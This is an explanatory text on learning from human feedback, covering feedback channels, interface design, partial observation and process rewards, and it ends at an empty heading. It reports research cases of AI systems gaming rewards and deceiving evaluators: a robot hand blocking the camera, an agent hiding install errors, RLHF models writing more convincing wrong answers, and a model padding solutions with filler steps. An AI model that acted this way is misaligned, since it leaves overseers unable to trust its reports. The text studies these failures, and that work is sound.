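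The first explanation, that some praise was encouragement, has better evidence. In another version, players could address a reward to Sophie itself, separately from rewards for what it had done. According to MacQuarrie, this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues describe the same result in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Once people had a button for motivation, they used the evaluation channel less for encouragement, and the agent learned better. Designers may therefore get more honest ratings by adding a separate button for encouragement.

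### Instructions and silence

People also need to know what a channel is for, and the program needs a rule for when they don't use it. Cederborg and colleagues studied both with 26 volunteers, who judged a player's moves in the video game Pac-Man. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They pressed neither key after about 30% of the moves.

The learning program treated each judgement as a label on the action, much like the message-reading learner that Ho and colleagues described. It assumed that a teacher is right with probability $C$, which Cederborg and colleagues set at 0.7. If $\Delta$ is the number of "correct" labels minus the number of "bad" labels for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is good is

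$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

One "correct" label gives 70%, two give 84% and three give 93%, while one label of each kind gives 50%. The agent multiplies this figure by the probability Q-learning assigns to the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The labels affect which moves the agent tries but don't change the game's rewards. Every agent eventually learned the game, so Cederborg and colleagues compared the agents' average performance over their first 1,000 games.

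The volunteers all watched the same recorded games, so nobody had a better or worse player to judge. In the first round, the instructions didn't mention silence. The second round used mirror images of the same recordings so that people wouldn't recognise them. This time, Cederborg and colleagues told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure that a move was the best. They told the other half that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

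| Source of the labels | Score on board 2 | Score on board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence counts as approval made their labels less useful. One likely reason is that people given these instructions were meant to label even second-best moves "bad" and leave most decent moves unlabeled. People given the opposite instructions were meant to label a move "bad" only if it could lose the game. Fatigue might explain some of the drop from the first round to the second, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two instructed groups, who judged the same games at the same stage. Each group had only 13 people, though. The study's narrow confidence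 intervals come from training 30 agents on each person's labels, so they are a poor guide to how much the results might differ with another 13 people.

People also did better than the program that knew a winning policy. The program labelled every departure from that policy as bad, including other ways of winning, whereas people accepted several good strategies.

Cederborg and colleagues then reused the labels from the first round and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. The agent scored higher when it treated silence as approval, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. But this result may depend on the recordings, in which the moves were better than random. Labelling every recorded move good worked better than labelling every one bad, so an agent could benefit from treating silence as approval whatever people meant by it. TAMER leaves its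 estimate unchanged when people are silent, which is more cautious when the agent's behaviour may be poor.

### One formula for many kinds of message

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a rating, a push on a robot's arm and a spoken complaint all as choices, so that one algorithm can handle them despite their differences. In each case the person could have done something else, and the algorithm can look for a reward function that would make her choice sensible.

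To apply this idea, a designer has to specify the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person was choosing from. The designer also needs a rule $\psi$, called the grounding, that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that a person whose true reward function is $r$ chooses option $c^*$ is then

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

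$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random, and when it is large, she almost always chooses the best option. With two clips as the options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used. If an option could stand for several behaviours, as a sentence usually can, the formula uses their average reward.

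Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to get past a rug. Suppose that reaching the goal adds 8 to the robot's reward and each step subtracts 1. The robot can cross the rug in four steps or go round it in six. If its owner minds it crossing the rug, doing so subtracts another 5. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her minding and not minding.

| | Cross the rug | Go round | Stand still |
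|---|---|---|---|
| Owner doesn't mind | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Owner minds | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot shows the owner both routes and she prefers the one round the rug. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives that answer a probability of 12% if she doesn't mind and 95% if she does, so by Bayes' rule the robot should now be about 89% sure that she minds.

Now suppose that nobody asks her anything, but she switches the robot off just as it is about to cross the rug. She could either switch it off, which would make it stand still, or do nothing and let it cross. An owner who didn't mind would switch it off only 2% of the time, and one who did would do so 73% of the time, so the robot should be about 98% sure that she minds. Switching it off seems unrelated to rugs, but it is stronger evidence than a direct answer because an owner who didn't mind would lose so much by stopping the robot.

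What the robot can learn from a person's choice depends on the alternatives she had. Both routes end at the goal, so her preference between them can't show whether the goal matters to her. If she demonstrates the task herself, she also rejects every path that stops short of the goal, so the robot can learn about the goal as well as the rug. The same reasoning helps a robot interpret language. Standing still would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but the robot can infer that its owner wants something else, because she would otherwise have told it to stand still.

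Nobody can see the full list of options, and a designer who gets it wrong will draw the wrong conclusions. The list also changes with the interface, so adding a button can change what the existing buttons mean. If the owner could have nudged the robot onto the longer route, switching it off suggests that she objects to more than the rug. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. A robot that took account of the unused channel ruled out more reward functions than one that didn't. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose between channels at random.

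The formula also assumes that people judge behaviour by its total reward, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have questioned. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that scores actions by their long-run value instead. Neither version has an obvious way to represent "keep trying", which isn't a choice between behaviours.

The robot combines several messages by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each channel. In one example, a designer wrote a reward function that worked well for a robot arm in two settings. Many other reward functions would have produced the same movements there but brought the arm too close to a person or a table elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues treated the designer's function as evidence and combined it with one improved movement and one comparison. All the reward functions that remained produced the right movement in four settings.

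A program can also select which kind of feedback to collect. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the program had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details.

### Expressiveness, effort and error

The most informative kind of input isn't always the best one to offer, because people have limited time and make mistakes. The number of possible answers sets a rough upper limit on how much information each kind can give. Choosing between two clips gives at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Picking the best of four gives at most two bits, and ranking all four gives at most about 4.6, since there are 24 possible orders. A rating from 1 to 10 gives at most 3.3 bits, while a demonstration can give far more.

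People rarely deliver the maximum. Metz and colleagues, in the 2024 framework that supplied the household robot example, draw on 141 papers to propose criteria for good feedback, including expressiveness, ease, precision and freedom from bias. Some of their comparisons are hypotheses, and they don't measure the channels against each other. Together with the account of choice above, they suggest roughly the following trade-offs:

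| Channel | What it can express | Effort | Likely trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good one piece of behaviour was | Low | Too much praise; earlier ratings affect later ones |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two is better | Low, but there are two to watch | Doesn't show whether either is acceptable |
| Groupwise comparison | The best of several, or an order | Grows with the group | The answer may depend on what else is in the group |
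| Correction | A better version of what the agent just did | Fairly high | People vary in how they would improve it |
| Demonstration | A whole way of doing the task | High | People vary most here, and may lack the skill |
| Language | Rules, reasons and exceptions | Varies | Meaning depends on context; translation adds errors |

Pairwise comparisons are the usual choice for chatbots. Metz and colleagues expect people to be most consistent when they compare behaviour they have just seen, because they have few options to choose from and a fixed point of reference. Their choices can still be biased, since people tend to favour answers that are longer or sound more expert, and may do so every time. Raters also can't say in a comparison that the better answer won for a bad reason. For open-ended tasks such as writing a story, or specialised tasks where experts' time is costly, Metz and colleagues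 recommend richer feedback, such as corrections and descriptions.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They used six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description was a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions, such as "states like these are bad". A program that knew the true reward produced all the ratings, comparisons and descriptions, and expert agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections, so no people took part.

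Each kind of feedback trained its own reward model, and a new agent then learned from that model alone. Comparisons had no special advantage. The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked better for a simulated swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

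When Metz and colleagues then added increasing amounts of error, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent would do. The reward models for Ant agreed closely with the true reward but produced weak agents, while a humanoid robot did almost as well as the experts with reward models that agreed much less. A designer who checks only how well a reward model predicts scores could therefore pick the wrong feedback channel.

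The experiment is better evidence of how informative each kind of feedback is than of how much effort it takes. Each kind got about 10,000 messages, although a person could make 10,000 comparisons much faster than 10,000 demonstrations. Descriptions had a further advantage because the program scored each group of situations by its true average reward, whereas a person would first have to understand what the situations had in common. If people gave the feedback and had a fixed number of hours for each kind, the ranking might well be different.

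Using all six kinds of feedback together didn't reliably help. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models and trained agents on that average. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, this worked as well as the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain of their predictions didn't fix this. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen kinds of feedback worked better than all six.

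## What the interface shows people

People can only judge what an interface shows them. If two behaviours look the same on screen, even a careful, honest judge will give them the same reward, and that reward won't teach the agent to prefer the one that does the task. The display therefore affects the learning objective as much as the feedback buttons do, even though nobody writes it into the reward function.

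A display also affects how people think the agent learns. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short account of the cake-baking game, reports that players changed how they gave rewards as they refined their ideas about Sophie. It recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for instance by looking at an object before using it.

### Gaze and other signs of uncertainty

Thomaz tested this with the version of the game that had guidance clicks. Before each action, the program found every action whose learned value was close to the highest, and Sophie looked at the object of each one for a second. Sophie therefore looked at several objects before choosing if several actions seemed about equally good, but only one if a single action was clearly best.

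Players who saw the gaze gave more of their guidance when Sophie needed it. With the gaze, 48% of players' guidance came when she was choosing among at least three actions (she never had more than five), compared with 36% without it. The share that came when she had three or fewer was 79% with the gaze and 85% without it. Both categories include choices among exactly three actions, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Both differences were statistically significant on one-tailed tests.

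With the gaze, Sophie also waited longer when it was uncertain, while in the other version the wait was always the same length. People may therefore have given some of the extra guidance because they had more time to click. The comparison covers only the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show that Sophie learned faster.

Thomaz found a larger practical effect with Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face. Participants had to teach it the names of three buttons and then get it to switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged when it didn't understand. For the other half, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and it revealed what it knew only when asked.

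With at most one error, the task took about as long with the signals (90 seconds) as without them (82 seconds). With two or more errors, it took 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without. People who could see where Leonardo was looking noticed at once when it had missed a gesture. Those who couldn't had to ask it to point to a button, which they did 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 in the other group. The analysis covered only 18 people. They gave instructions instead of rewards, but mistakes that a teacher doesn't notice are a problem for both kinds of training.

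### Graphs of performance and uncertainty

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two displays on people training Tetris agents over the internet. One group saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A second group saw a similar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, and a third saw no graph. The trainers could return as often as they liked for a week, and the study analysed 51 of them.

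| | No graph | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time (no graph = 1) | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Feedback given (no graph = 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both graphs clearly got people to train for longer and give more feedback. Their effect on how well the agents played is much less certain. The agents in the performance group did best and those in the uncertainty group did worst, but neither difference from the group without a graph was statistically significant (p = 0.267 and p = 0.24). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the performance graph as improving the agents' play.

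The way the program calculated uncertainty may explain why the uncertainty graph harmed learning, if it did. The program measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback, so any feedback lowered the bar on the graph, whether or not it was correct. Li and colleagues found that trainers who saw this graph spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall heap in the middle, where feedback was probably of little use. They suspect that these trainers were trying to reduce the displayed uncertainty instead of teaching good play.

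The performance graph had the advantage of showing the task objective itself, since the goal of Tetris is to clear lines. A designer can't draw such a graph for tasks whose success nobody knows how to measure, which are the tasks where people most need to supply the reward.

### A hand in front of the camera

The Tetris trainers could see the whole board, but a camera view can mislead the people judging an agent. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained by the method of Christiano and colleagues to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

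From that angle, evaluators couldn't judge depth well enough to tell that the hand was not touching the object. They approved clips in which it seemed to have succeeded, and the reward model learned to score such clips highly. More comparisons from the same camera would only have made the model more confident in those scores. OpenAI could fix the problem only after somebody noticed that the hand wasn't holding anything. It added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth, and the task and the learning algorithm could stay the same.

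### The theory of partial observation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this happens. They assume that a person sees only some of what the agent did and fills in the rest from her own expectations. Let $s$ be everything that happened in a run, $G(s)$ its true return and $O(s)$ what the person saw. Her belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability she gives to each run $s'$ that might lie behind what she saw. To her, the run is worth

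$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

She compares runs by this value, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues. Standard RLHF treats her answers as comparisons of the true return, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant.

Sometimes she will overestimate a run and sometimes she will underestimate it. If $\bar{E}^+$ is a policy's average overestimate and $\bar{E}^-$ its average underestimate, then

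$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

where $J$ is the policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average return in the person's eyes. A policy can therefore look better in three ways. It can do the task better, get the person to overestimate it more, or get her to underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if people overestimate it more than they would the best policy and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if people underestimate it less than they would the best policy but its true return is lower. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Spending the full hour on the details of that work would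 leave the adviser better informed but the student worse off.

They prove that if the policy RLHF favours isn't truly the best, and RLHF wouldn't also accept the best policy, then the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults. This follows from the equation, because the favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so it must have a higher $\bar{E}^+$, a lower $\bar{E}^-$ or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, but it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anybody.

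#### Hiding an error message

In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can try to install a second package, CUDA. If this fails, an error appears in the log unless the agent has added a short command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same message with or without that command. The agent can also skip the installation, which leaves no message.

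Suppose a failed installation scores −5 and hiding the error subtracts another point. A log with no CUDA message could then mean either a hidden failure, worth −6, or no attempt, worth 0. If the user thinks these are equally likely, she values such a log at −3.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True return | Return in the user's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and left the error visible | An error | −5 | −5 |
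| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Made no attempt | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

Hiding a failure lowers the true return by 1 point but raises the return the user perceives by 2, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates the return by 3 points each time a failure is hidden. She could prevent it by being more suspicious, since the agent does better to leave errors visible once she is more than five-sixths (83%) sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

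But suspicion can cause overjustification. In another example, the agent can choose to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The attempt works half the time, and the agent gains 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A normal installation leaves a message only if it fails. The agent can also ask for a long log that proves success, but this subtracts 1 point because the user dislikes reading it.

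A normal attempt to install NumPy is actually the best choice, worth 2 points on average. But suppose that when the user sees no message, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent has installed it. A silent success then looks worth just 0.5 to her, and a normal attempt looks worth −0.25 on average. An attempt with the long log looks worth 1.5, so the agent learns to produce the log she doesn't want. If she were instead 90% sure that silence meant success, doing nothing would look worth 4.5 and a normal attempt only 1.75, so the agent would learn to do nothing.

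#### Allowing for what people can't see

One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the person can see and what she believes about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of these examples, with a program standing in for the user. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

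The correction can't recover information that the feedback never contained. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. No number of comparisons can show how she would value these two cases separately, so a reward model could fit all her answers and still favour hiding errors. The correction also requires knowledge of her beliefs, which differ from person to person. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, her average estimate would be right even if she saw nothing. In practice, the policy changes throughout training, and she would have to work out that an empty log now means something different. It may be simpler to show her the missing information, as OpenAI did with the white lines. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the agent about what they can't see,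 though this works only if the answers are truthful.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

People can miss things even when everything is on the screen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a language model's answers under time limits, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Correct decisions earned higher pay.

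For the questions, the study used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

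| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave barely any more correct answers than before, so approval rose almost entirely because people accepted more mistakes. The evaluators worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

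Before RLHF, the question-answering model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or made up evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable. The programming model wrote less readable code after RLHF, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

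These results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of how often models mislead people. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The question-answering model, Llama 2, was built to read at most 4,096 tokens at a time, but the passages averaged about 5,000, so it may often have lacked the information to answer correctly. Its main way to earn more reward would then have been to argue more persuasively. Developers can also avoid the problem in programming with more thorough tests, and Lambert describes rewards from automatic checks as a standard part of later training. When no program can check an answer, the reward still depends on what a person notices in the time available.

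Wen and colleagues tried to detect the problem by checking their programming model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. The method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

### Displays designed to change people's judgements

When people miss things, designers can try to improve their judgements through the interface. A display corrects a judgement when it lets people distinguish between outcomes that matter to the task, as the white lines did. But people may also respond to the display itself, as the Tetris trainers may have done with the uncertainty graph. Their answers change in both cases, so a designer needs an independent standard to tell whether the display corrected a judgement or created one.

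#### Steering people towards the algorithm's assumptions

In earlier work, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the algorithm's assumption because people seem to judge clips by regret (their distance from the best possible behaviour) more than by total reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead changed the interface so that people would choose as the algorithm assumed.

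The researchers first taught people the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then had people compare short clips of the game. A clip where the vehicle picks up coins might have the higher total reward, while one where it heads straight for the destination has the lower regret. A person who knows the rules could reasonably choose either clip, depending on whether she thinks the question is about reward or regret.

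In the first experiment, one group of about 40 people saw each clip's total reward beside it, a second group of similar size saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told people to use the numbers, but each display significantly shifted their choices towards clips that did better on the measure shown. The algorithm also learned good reward functions more often from these choices than from the third group's. A designer couldn't use these displays in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. If a program displayed its own estimate instead, errors in that estimate might well mislead people.

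The second experiment taught people to calculate either total reward or regret for themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the measure they had been taught. But the algorithm learned worse reward functions from the people trained to use total reward than from people with no such training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is that different reward functions can fit the same comparisons of total reward. Training people to choose the way the algorithm assumes therefore doesn't help if their choices still fit too many reward functions.

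When people applied their training to a different game, those taught to use total reward still did so, but those taught to use regret chose much like an untrained group. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and regret is harder to calculate than total reward. Untrained people's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

The simplest change was to the wording of the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" Each group had nine or ten people.

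| Question | What it was meant to encourage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Judging by total reward | Small but significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Judging by regret | No significant shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Judging by rewards so far and the vehicle's prospects at the end | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards regret |

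Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the third question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. They illustrate the difference between decisions and outcomes with a lottery, where winning is a better outcome than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. Their question was meant to make people think about outcomes, but it made them think more about decisions. A designer who hadn't tested the wording would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the answers.

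They argue that their changes affect how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is a safe assumption in these experiments, because people had learned the value of every coin and move from the instructions. The true reward function was also known, which gave the study an independent standard. But people who judge a chatbot's advice have their own views about what makes it good, and asking which answer has "better immediate outcomes" could change what they value as well as how they report it.

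#### Breaking answers into separate claims

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make long chatbot answers easier to compare. Their interface uses a language model to split two answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information, then lists the two sets side by side. Claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear in paler grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers, and people can still read the original text.

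In the main test, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface, choosing the more helpful answer each time. Shi and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it matched the label in an existing set of human preferences. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary interface and 66.3% with DxHF. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 points. Both gains were statistically significant. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

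In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and about 63% without the grey shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, although people rated the full interface most useful.

DxHF's main test uses a weaker standard than Wen and colleagues' study, where every answer was known to be right or wrong. Its labels came from earlier evaluators who had read the same kind of long answers and may have missed the same things. Agreeing with them more often could mean that people read more carefully, or that the interface directed everyone's attention to the same points. The shading could direct attention in this way because a program decides which claims look important. Shi and colleagues recognise the risk of bias and let people turn the extra features off.

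The interface also doesn't check whether a claim is true. An invented statistic would appear as a short, clear statement, perhaps in dark type because it bears directly on the question. Separating it from the surrounding argument might make it easier to doubt, or make it look like an established fact. The study didn't test this, since it left out questions that required specialist knowledge. The interface also isn't suited to judging tone, style or whether an answer is coherent. One participant warned that analysing the claims could mislead people who didn't also read the whole text.

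## Rewards for intermediate steps in language-model training

A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning step by step and then giving an answer. A program can compare that answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, called an outcome reward. A process reward scores each step instead, usually with a reward model that predicts whether the step is correct.

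An outcome reward gives little information about where a solution went wrong. If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, training on the outcome reward makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. A process reward can single out step seven. Trainers usually add process rewards to the reward for a correct answer, which makes them shaping rewards, like the bicycle's bonus for heading towards the goal. Here the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step.

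### How people labelled steps in 2023

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people check solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a standard set of hard maths problems. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and any other step was negative. The labellers could see the right answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one route. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

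At first, the labellers chose between several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded sensible but made almost no progress. Lightman and colleagues then switched to complete solutions and ended each task at the first negative step. They mostly chose solutions that had the wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. The final collection had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

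"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions and did not train GPT-4 on its scores. It multiplied the probabilities that each solution's steps were correct and picked the solution with the highest product. With 1,860 attempts per problem, this method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. These test results are now of historical interest, but later researchers still train reward models on the paper's step labels.

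The product counted neutral steps as correct, so it didn't distinguish steps that made progress from steps that were merely correct. This choice hardly affected the ranking of finished solutions (counting neutral steps as wrong gave 77.4%). It matters much more when a model can earn reward by writing extra steps.

### Padding a solution with trivial steps

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to every acceptable step and the trainer adds up the scores without discounting. A correct five-step solution earns 4.5, while twenty trivial steps, such as restating the problem in different words, earn 18.

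If a correct answer earns another 5 points, the five-step solution gets 9.5 and still scores lower. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 20 would give it the higher score, but the model could then earn 42.5 by solving the problem and adding twenty trivial steps. This is a reward loop, and only the response length limit ends it.

Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, reverses the ranking, since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59 and $0.9^{20}$ about 0.12. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a step reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. But even a good step then slightly lowers the total reward, which gives the model an incentive to leave out useful checks.

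Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, pad its solutions with empty remarks during training. They rewarded the model with the sum of its step scores plus 5 for a correct answer. A program produced the step labels by having a larger model continue the solution from each step eight times and marking the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty remark passes this test easily because it doesn't stop the larger model from solving the problem.

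When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote very short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which scored between about 0.1 and 0.2 but added to the total of 146. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. A model trained on correct answers alone reached 30.6%.

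Simple corrections for length may not stop padding from being rewarded. Gao and colleagues padded some correct solutions themselves and found that the padded version could still get a higher return after they subtracted a fixed penalty per step or divided the scores by the number of steps. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, a trivial step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.8.

### Rewarding the change in score

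Potential-based shaping rewards each step by how much it changes a score, so a model gains nothing by padding its solution with trivial steps. Suppose a reward model scores a whole partial solution from 0 to 1 and gives the bare problem 0.3. Twenty trivial steps leave the score at 0.3 and earn nothing. Five useful steps might raise it to 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, earning 0.6 in total. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, so the total depends only on the first and last scores, not on the number of steps.

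The proof also requires a score of zero once the solution ends, so here the trainer deducts 0.9 at the end. Every solution, right or wrong, then gets the same total of −0.3 from its steps. Without this deduction, the reward model's score for the finished solution becomes part of the goal, and the language model may earn more reward by making wrong answers more convincing.

Step rewards are guaranteed to preserve the original goal if the trainer also rewards correct answers, sets each step's reward to exactly the change in score, and counts the final score as zero. They replace that goal when nobody checks the answer, or when the model can gain more reward from its steps than it loses by getting the answer wrong.

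*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping and says they are harder to hack than outcome rewards. This is too generous, because the guarantee applies only when the reward is the change in score from one step to the next, and Gao and colleagues' model easily exploited a reward that summed the scores. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is more careful, defining its ideal step reward as a difference in potential but claiming no guarantee because the true value of a partial proof is unknown. However, the guarantee also holds when the scores are inaccurate.

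Shaping that keeps the guarantee shifts the value of every continuation by the same amount, so on average it can't favour one over another. It can still make the training signal less noisy and help algorithms that update their estimates before the answer is complete. But many systems for training language models wait for the complete solution, which may be why most of the methods researchers have tried give up the guarantee.

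### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what a model can earn from its steps. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 receives no reward, and one that scores 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.5. Padding the solution with extra steps no longer increases the total reward, although the model can still avoid penalties by writing fewer steps that score below the threshold.

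Differencing rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, $r_k = p_k - p_{k+1}$. The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. The rewards from any earlier step onwards then add up to that step's score, so twenty trivial steps that each score 0.9 receive 0.9 in total instead of 18. This resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the score that comes after the step instead of the one before it. A step's score therefore still affects whether the model prefers that step to another, and the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply.

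| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, clipped and differenced scores | 31.4% |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy little compared with rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues used them together on six models. Accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models always chose the most likely next token. It rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

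### Progress measured by a second model

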